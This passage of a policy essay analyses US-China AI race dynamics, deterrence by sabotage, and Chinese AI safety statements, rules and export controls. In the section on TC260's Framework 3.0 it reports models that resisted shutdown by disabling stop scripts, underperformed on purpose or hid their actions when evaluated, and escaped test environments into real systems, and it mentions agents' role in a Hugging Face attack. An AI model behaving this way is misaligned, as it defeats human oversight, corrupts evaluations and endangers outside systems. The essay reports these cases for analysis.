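- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum computation to train. The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, an amount developers could use without permission. If a country refused to comply, the coalition would start with diplomacy, sanctions and controls on chip exports, and could go as far as disrupting the country's AI projects.

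The authors accept that this would give up the American lead and impose heavy costs on industry. They say that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to it, so they propose starting with smaller transparency measures.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) argue against racing without claiming that catastrophe is likely. They accept racing advocates' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive, but argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would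 gain overwhelming power over their own country.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs for one country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, racing is the better choice only if the rival races too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is better whatever the rival does. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. A government could therefore keep to an agreement even if it thought the other side would probably cheat, which is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

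The numbers are invented, however, and the result depends heavily on how much a country gains by winning alone. If winning alone were worth 8, the rival would need at least a one-in-three chance of holding back for restraint to be the better choice. If it were worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not help. A government that saw the military advantage of superintelligence but thought it was easy to control might well value winning that highly. Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed governments, so their argument is weakest against a rival that understands the power of superintelligence but not the danger.

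Critics can also accept the logic but dispute the odds. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational government would still race. The government believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers any result of China building one as disastrous as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10% risk. If the chance of losing control were close to 100%, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, racing would be the worse choice.

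Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments work hard to prevent far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power. That is a good reason to reduce the risk, but it does not answer the example, where holding back is even riskier. A more convincing reply is that an agreement could lower the 20%. If it fell to 5%, holding back would become the safer choice.

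The example also treats Chinese domination as no better than extinction, which makes sense only from the viewpoint of a state. By contrast, when scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

How much restraint the argument supports therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe. Someone nearly certain of catastrophe should prefer even halting alone to racing, though it would gain only a few months. At a probability of 10%, the argument mainly supports negotiating and gives much less guidance on what to do if negotiations fail.

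### Why a bid for dominance invites attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns against any attempt to win the AI competition outright with a government project to build superintelligence. Its argument does not rely on China being cautious or trustworthy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang joined in this warning only two months after placing his advertisement about winning the "AI war".

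They expect rivals to stop one another with threats of sabotage, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker could expect its own destruction. It works as follows:

1. A country begins a project that could produce superintelligence, for instance by handing AI research over entirely to AI systems.
2. Its rivals fear failure and success alike. If the country loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it could dominate them all.
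3. The rivals can interfere. Their spies find out what to target, and then insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training. If that fails, the rivals can openly attack the computers or their power supply, and in the last resort they can bomb the data centre.
4. The country cannot reliably protect itself. An underground data centre would take several years longer to build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.
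5. The country expects to lose the project before it is finished, so it does not try, or it accepts inspections to prove that the project is harmless.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default but has to be maintained. They propose that governments agree on which actions count as escalation, build data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them. In the long run, they would like countries to develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

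Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to provoke attacks. They point out that weak security would let rivals steal an American project's work and keep pace with it, while good security would give them more reason to attack the project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a superintelligence project before the project succeeds, so it has to notice in time. As Sinha noted, a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its AI is doing, and there is no obvious point at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A rival could act too late to stop the project, or so early that it starts a conflict over a harmless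 commercial service.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. They also say that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest, in an idea which they call speculative, that AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules.

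Neither answer is fully convincing. Companies can improve their security, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly because, they argue, nobody could verify it, but if deterrence also needs inspections, it has much less of an advantage over a treaty than they suggest. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), treats the likelihood and stability of such a standoff as open questions.

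### Where the arguments conflict

These arguments support partly incompatible policies. Hendrycks and colleagues want each country to prepare cyberattacks on the other's AI projects and to make sure the other knows it. If mistrust drives the race, as Xiao thinks, such preparations would probably make the race worse.

The two groups also disagree about how much AI development has to stop. Scher and colleagues would forbid training on the scale of today's best models. Hendrycks and colleagues would let countries keep improving their AI and competing for military and economic strength, as long as none of them tried to build superintelligence. Hendrycks's group doubts that armed forces would agree to halt at dangerous capabilities such as hacking, because those are the capabilities they want.

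Even people who want a treaty disagree about enforcement. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement would probably be unnecessary, because leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat.

Security is another point of conflict, this time with people who want to protect the American lead. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies protect their models against well-funded terrorists, but not against the most determined efforts of the strongest states. That fits a standoff in which each side must be able to sabotage the other's projects. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks poor security at American companies is one of the main ways China could catch up.

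In practice, these proposals differ most in what the West could do if China refused to hold back. Xiao's narrow exchanges and the inspections in MIRI's draft both need China's cooperation. Sabotage does not, so a country could in principle pause its own frontier development while threatening to disable a rival's. But it would have to threaten a nuclear power and be believed.

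## What China's leaders and official documents say about catastrophic AI risk

The case for Western restraint depends partly on whether China's leaders see the danger. Chinese officials have publicly acknowledged catastrophic AI risk since 2023. Their statements have become more specific and have come from higher offices, but they have not committed China to developing AI more slowly.

### From Bletchley to Xi's speech in Shanghai

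In November 2023 China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, in England. They agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and listed problems of control among the causes. The declaration imposes no duties, and its wording was a compromise between many governments, so it is weak evidence of what worried officials in Beijing. A few weeks earlier Xi had announced China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, also a diplomatic document, under which developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

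In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee used its Third Plenum to tell officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Ministries have to follow a plenum decision. But the instruction is a single clause that doesn't describe the danger, and it comes straight after a clause about cybersecurity. The Chinese word translated as "safety", anquan, can also mean "security", so the Central Committee could just as easily have had hacking or censorship in mind as AI systems escaping human control.

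In January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the seven-person Politburo Standing Committee, warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI. In April, the full Politburo, made up of the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, held a study session on AI. At these sessions, an expert lectures, Xi speaks, and state media publish a summary. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and he called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

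The computer scientist Zheng Nanning gave the April lecture. Three months later he warned publicly that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. It isn't publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing, but the leadership was briefed by someone who considers the danger real.

Zheng gave his warning at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, where the government also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan proposed that countries assess AI risks, build testing systems and share information about threats. It is a diplomatic proposal written in general terms, and it does not bind any Chinese company.

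Xi spoke at WAIC in person for the first time in July 2026. He said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This widely quoted line repeats the 2023 initiative almost word for word, but his use of the term *shikong* (loss of control) was new. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his "first known mention" of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. He had warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January 2026. Outsiders see only summaries of those sessions, so he may have discussed losing control of AI earlier in private.

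Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave prominence to the risks of AI and the need for early warning, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or include it in a list as a formality. Xi had also spoken about AI safety at some length a few days earlier, at a national science conference.

Arcesati suggests that Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks might reflect worry about flaws in the design of models. But TC260, the CAC's standards committee, was already using both terms. In 2024 it sorted AI risks into inherent risks and risks of application. A year later it added secondary or "derivative" risks, which include job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Xi may have borrowed the regulator's vocabulary. If so, his wording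 is little evidence of his own view of AI, though it does suggest that the regulator's work reaches him.

### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework ranks far below a speech by Xi but is much more detailed. It is not mandatory, though regulators may follow it when supervising companies, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

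TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last under "ethical risks". It says AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and "attempt to seize control from humans". It proposes little to prevent this. Its only technical measures for ethical risks are filtering data to prevent discrimination and emergency controls for AI in important sectors.

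The 2025 edition added that the scenario could result from a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website, cited by The Straits Times, said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, which is very close to a description of existential risk.

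TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as something that has partly begun. In the preface the drafters write that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. They promise to study common rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). A separate box describes behaviour that the industry has reported:

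- Some models refused to shut down and changed or disabled the script that would have stopped them.
- Others recognised that they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real systems outside.

The last of these matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The drafters attribute such failures partly to too little "safety alignment" (安全对齐) during training, which leaves a model without a firm grasp of the rules it should follow. Western safety researchers would recognise both the examples and the explanation.

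In the first edition, published in 2024, TC260 already wrote that AI could greatly reduce the expertise a person needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training and to trace how customers used their systems. The 2025 edition repeated the advice about training data and, Sheehan and Singer report, added that terrorists might obtain such knowledge from models that look up outside documents while they answer. Removing sensitive data from training does not stop a model from finding it in those documents, so the earlier advice does not fully address this risk.

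In the section of Framework 3.0 on cyberattacks, TC260 expects attackers to instruct AI in everyday language and perhaps to build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. It also considers that an agent with a legitimate task might break the rules to complete it and start an attack nobody asked for. In severe cases, it says, this could cause large-scale security incidents without warning. AI Safety in China reported in the same month that the Chinese regulator had flagged risks from combining AI and biology.

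Open-weight models matter especially for China because its companies release so many of them. In 2024 TC260 noted only that flaws in a base model pass to the models other people build on it. In 2025 it added that criminals could use open models to train "malicious models", but it proposed little more than better assessment, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. By 2026 it had stated the central problem, which is that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and the developer cannot repair every copy. In the same paragraph, TC260 criticised closed models because their rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Most leading American models are closed, so its criticisms apply to both countries' industries.

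Despite these additions, the framework's third edition still calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It calls for regulators to use "sandboxes", controlled trials in which companies can make mistakes and correct them. It also repeats Xi's formulas about human control, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, some of which date from the April 2025 Politburo session. So the regulator's experts follow the leadership's language as well as supplying some of it.

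### How high the danger ranks

The think tank CAICT has published the clearest official-sounding ranking of AI dangers. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT acknowledged in a November 2025 report that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but made this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Giving a distant danger low priority is reasonable only if a government can prepare quickly once the danger comes closer, and most people who worry about loss of control believe preparation takes many years.

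CAICT's testing suggests that its researchers know about the more extreme dangers but, in line with this ranking, spend more of their effort on nearer ones. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, notes that CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update a year later reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts. CAICT has also tested coding models for misuse in cyberattacks and found that most lacked adequate safeguards.

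They have not dropped the subject, however. Ding found that CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks. Its preface presents safety mainly as a condition for growth. It compares AI development to a flywheel and argues that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside it.

The November ranking also predates Xi's speech and the incidents of summer 2026. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. She was talking about agents that already exist, so her concern is compatible with CAICT's view that AGI is far away.

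Other advisers would go further than either body. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has discussed how to define the point at which developers should slow or halt training. This is much closer to what Amodei and Lifland want than anything in Xi's speech. Liu's employer makes him hard to dismiss as an isolated academic, but he does not set policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* warned in 2025 that much of the lively Chinese debate about AI governance seemed to have little influence on the government, which had become more cautious about new laws.

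China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries is the China AI Safety & Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, whereas the British institute is part of the government and has its own staff to test models. CnAISDA mainly gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to. Neither it nor the British institute has the power to hold back a dangerous model. The word "development" in CnAISDA's name fits the usual official formula that development and safety deserve equal weight.

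The Foreign Ministry has responded coolly to the American calls for a slower pace but has not clearly rejected them. On 15 September 2026 a spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that AI's "incredible speed" made it more important to strengthen safeguards and stop it "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In the reported remarks, he neither endorsed slowing down nor argued against it. He said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should take the main role. A Foreign Ministry warning about "fearmongering" that month sounded more hostile, but it was not a decision to reject the calls.

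Chinese policy so far appears to aim at managing the risks while development continues. According to The Standard, officials treat AI as powerful but governable, and rely on standards, testing and state oversight to contain the danger. Since early 2026 they have also pushed for AI in every industry to revive economic growth. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

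### Why officials talk about it

The simplest explanation is that officials are worried, though Arcesati doubts that the leaders share Western researchers' specific concern. She finds no clear sign that they have in mind alignment, the problem of building AI whose goals match those of its makers. "Controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi spoke, the Party's main theory journal published an essay with a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement.

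Arcesati wrote before TC260 released Framework 3.0, which describes models that deceive testers and resist shutdown. Those passages plainly concern alignment, so her doubt no longer applies to the regulator's technical experts. It still applies to Xi, who has mentioned loss of control without saying how it might happen. He could have approved such a general warning without studying the argument behind it.

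Political control is part of what Chinese officials mean by safety. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* notes that Framework 3.0 covers the catastrophic dangers that Americans discuss but adds threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. The framework also classes foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. The article contrasts the American fear of technology escaping human control with Chinese officials' fear of it escaping the order of state and society. State Security Minister Chen Yixin was worried about what Americans might do with AI they controlled when he wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

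Yet a party preoccupied with control also has a strong motive to fear AI that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer describe this as the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Concerns about political content and runaway AI compete for attention more than they contradict each other. A chatbot that criticises the Party embarrasses officials immediately, whereas a runaway system is still mostly a forecast. Political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

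Some of the language is also aimed at developing countries. At WAIC in 2026, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, says Beijing wants friends outside the West, and that Xi's line about protecting the diversity of civilisations was meant for them, not Washington.

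Diplomacy explains the promises of access and equality better than the warnings. A government that wants poorer countries to adopt its AI gains little by telling them that the technology might escape control. TC260 first described a possible loss of control in 2024, in a document that mostly served to guide Chinese standards. Xi's speech is more ambiguous because he was addressing both foreign guests and the Chinese public.

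Lu thinks the concern grew as Chinese models improved. While they lagged, Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it was enough to regulate applications such as chatbots. Now that the models are close to the frontier, part of the danger comes from China's own AI. Beijing also wants to look like a credible leader to the scientists and former heads of state who have called for international red lines on AI. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

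The dates support part of her account. Chinese officials signed the Bletchley Declaration and wrote about AI seizing control when China's models were well behind, so the idea did not depend on catching up. Senior officials have since discussed it more prominently. Better models are a plausible reason, but so is growing evidence that AI misbehaves. Xi spoke shortly before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot explain his speech. It probably influenced the wording of Framework 3.0 two months later.

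There is good evidence that the regulator's experts and advisers such as Zheng are sincerely concerned. The evidence is weaker for Xi and the rest of the leadership, though stronger than it was a year earlier. If Lu is right, concern should keep growing as Chinese models improve. That would weaken the claim that China is indifferent, but it would also mean that Beijing will be most worried when it has the best chance of winning the AI race.

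### Cheap and costly statements

A statement is strong evidence of concern only if an unconcerned government would have been unlikely to make it. By that test, much of the record is weak evidence. Any government can sign a declaration that imposes no duties, call for a bigger role for the United Nations, or urge other countries to be careful with military AI, as a Chinese diplomat did at the UN in September 2026. Chen's warning about American models is weaker still, because it served China's interests whether or not he believed it.

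Xi's speech is somewhat stronger evidence of concern about AI risk. Chinese officials and companies treat such speeches as guidance, and a leader who cared only about speed would have had reason not to encourage the regulators. Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules about what companies may publish. If those rules don't appear, the speech will be weaker evidence of concern.

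TC260's comments on open-weight models also matter more than their low rank suggests. Xi used the same WAIC speech to reaffirm China's commitment to open-source AI, which Schaefer calls a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The committee admitted that nobody can repair every copy of a released model, which gave foreign critics an argument against one of China's most successful exports. It had little reason to admit this unless its experts believed it.

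China would give up more by restricting those models than by admitting the problem. By late October 2026 it had introduced new export controls on AI, although AI Safety in China judged that they would not end open-weight releases. Even a severe restriction would be hard to interpret. When the idea first appeared in the press, Arcesati pointed out that Beijing might want to stop know-how from leaking abroad without being concerned about alignment.

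Delays within China are more informative, provided the reason for them is clear. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. The Standard takes this as proof that China can delay a product when officials think governance has fallen behind. The delay does show that Beijing will accept a commercial cost for something it cares about. But China's binding rules were mainly concerned with political content, so the delay is weak evidence of what Beijing would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

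A public threshold of the kind Liu has discussed would require China to give up more than any other statement would, because it would set in advance the point at which Chinese developers had to stop. Statements from Washington can also be judged by what the speaker gives up. Xi has acknowledged the danger more directly than Trump has, but neither leader gave up anything by speaking.

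## What Chinese rules require of frontier developers

China has no law specifically for frontier AI. Its most important binding rules for developers are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. They cover generative AI offered to the public in China but exempt research and purely internal use, so most legal duties begin shortly before release.

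### From training to release

A Chinese company training a new model to offer as a chatbot needs no permit to start, however much computing power it uses, and does not have to test for dangerous abilities during training. But the 2023 measures require it to obtain its training data lawfully and without infringing copyright or privacy. Under a supporting standard that TC260 published in 2024, it should also reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

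Binding trial measures from 2023 also require an ethics review for some projects. A committee inside the institution examines the project, and outside experts repeat the review for certain kinds of work, including models that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people. A committee could ask about weapons or loss of control, but the measures don't prescribe a test for either.

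Before launch, the company has to carry out a security assessment and file the model with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that covers nearly every public chatbot. The company, or a tester it hires, writes the assessment and sends it to the CAC's provincial office with details of the training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Provincial officials try out the model and forward the application to Beijing. The company can't launch until the CAC accepts the filing, so filing works much like a licence.

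The assessment follows the same TC260 standard. Besides political content, its 31 risks cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The 2024 text sets these pass marks:

- The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
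- It writes at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested.
- It writes at least 500 more that the model ought to answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those tested. This stops a company from passing with a model that refuses anything to do with politics.

None of the 31 risks concerns whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a network or escape its operators' control. The questions on terrorism and violence come closest, but they check whether a model spreads forbidden content, not how much it could help a competent attacker. The general provisions of the 2024 text tell companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for misuse in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. But they include no questions or pass marks for these risks, so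 a model could pass every required test and still have all of these abilities.

If the company finds its model producing illegal content after release, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Since September 2025 it has also had to label AI-generated content. Separate binding measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, generally give companies four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial regulator.

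Chinese rules do not require frontier developers to report to the public, as Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. He describes how the developer Z.ai published a list of security flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. Chinese rules control how companies disclose such flaws, so the state may learn much that outsiders do not.

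### Newer rules and standards

The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The article is binding and outranks the 2023 measures, but it is addressed to the government, which must support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It creates no specific new duty for developers, though ministries can now cite it when they write one.

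China covers extreme risks mostly in voluntary documents. TC260's incident-response guidelines of September 2025, for example, sort incidents at generative AI services into four levels: ordinary, relatively serious, serious and especially serious. The levels help a company decide how urgently to respond and whom to involve. China uses the same levels for cybersecurity incidents in general, where reporting is mandatory.

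In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group solely for AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre that tests information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A few days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026:

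- classifying AI applications by their security risk,
- assessing how mature companies' security is,
- chatbots that imitate people,
- AI agents,
- safety guardrails,
- data security and personal information.

Work on agents and guardrails could help prevent loss of control, but none of the six priorities is specifically about loss of control or weapons.

CAICT went further in February 2026, when it added "frontier safety" to its voluntary benchmark. The new category covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and its first results were about agents that run on personal devices. CAICT also publishes results without naming the models, so a company whose model does badly suffers little embarrassment.

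Voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice. The TC260 content standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have to meet it for the CAC to accept their filings. The CAC could add tests for weapons or loss of control in the same way, without a new law. This would suit the CAC, which, according to Geopolitechs, keeps its influence through TC260's work.

China has no general AI law in force, though one has been under discussion for years. The State Council put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then in 2025 replaced it with a vaguer promise of legislation for AI's "healthy development". Two groups of legal scholars have kept writing their own versions. In spring 2026 a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed requiring developers to monitor for and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. A group around the China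 University of Political Science and Law called for frontier safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, these ideas are now more likely to appear in a national law if there is one, but in October it was still reporting on experts' drafts.

### Why Beijing promotes open weights

The 2023 measures regulate services, so it is unclear whether they would cover a company that only published a model's weights and ran no chatbot. The question rarely arises because most Chinese developers publish weights and also run a chatbot. But this focus on services means that publishing weights, the hardest kind of release to reverse, has been regulated the least.

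Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain why the government has tolerated open release. China is short of computing power, and open release lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a published model. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run one offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Abroad, free models attract poorer countries, and one Chinese law professor expects those countries to "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with the models.

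Chinese companies have their own reasons to release model weights. A product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) said that Americans would not trust a Chinese model they could use only through the company's servers. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* adds that a developer with few chips struggles to serve customers and train its next model at the same time. If customers run the model themselves, the developer can keep more of its chips for training.

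Some Chinese experts want tighter rules for the strongest models. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic models would only have to file them, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and models that bear directly on national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the release of weights that could help someone synthesise biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University see no urgent need for regulation, but they want a permanent centre to assess open models because a jump in capability could quickly make it urgent.

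A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have the computers to run the largest models at a dangerous scale and the United States has stronger models anyway. This isn't very reassuring, because hackers evidently don't need the American government's resources to misuse a Chinese model. According to *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

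By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public, though the idea had not entered legislation. Kendra Schaefer, on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks only a major security incident could reverse Beijing's policy on open weights. Judging by Beijing's handling of COVID-19, she would expect it to stop open-weight releases without telling others what had happened.

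### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 licence requirements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal on 3 December. One part is already binding, and since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry.

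The proposed bans cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the criteria include success at escaping sandboxes and self-replicating. This is the closest a Chinese rule with legal force has come to setting a threshold for loss of control. Other bans cover models trained on the most sensitive class of state data and high-performance agents for sensitive government or military uses.

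For the best general models, companies would need a licence to export weights, source code and other core technology. A model is covered if it meets any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares with existing Chinese models:

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
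| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| In the world's top ten on some measure | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

The licence requirement has large exceptions. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases of restricted models would get "automatic" licences. The Commerce Ministry says such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. Colville notes that automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. Foreign customers could keep using the models through apps or the developer's servers, but installing one on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

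The ministry's first stated reason is safety. A spokesperson said malicious groups could use such technology to threaten "the shared security of humanity", and that controls would help keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The details suggest mixed motives. ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models, chip designs and computing clusters mainly as protection for intellectual property, and says China has recently used the same list for technologies that give it leverage over other countries. The October package also covers methods of making solar cells, but its proposed ban on exporting techniques for making pathogens more dangerous is hard to explain as trade policy.

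Export controls would do little to slow AI development, because a Chinese company could still build a model that met the criteria for an export ban and use it in China. The ministry offers the easiest licences for open release, which suggests that its main worry about frontier models is not that nobody can recall them. The bans on offensive cyber technology are a better sign of concern, because automatic licensing does not apply to them.

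Washington has also restricted access to strong models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Neither government's export controls limit what its own developers may build.

### Could Beijing stop a developer?

Past interventions leave little doubt that the Chinese government can stop a technology company from doing business. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators halted a share sale by the financial company Ant Group that would have been the largest in history. In July 2021 the CAC ordered Chinese app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed in New York. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.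 It has also twice stopped approving new video games for months.

The Manus case is closer to frontier AI. Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. ChinaTalk recounts that Chinese authorities still reviewed the deal on security grounds and had it reversed. The 2020 addition of algorithms to the export list gave Beijing similar power over the sale of TikTok. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that the first Trump administration was trying to force that sale.

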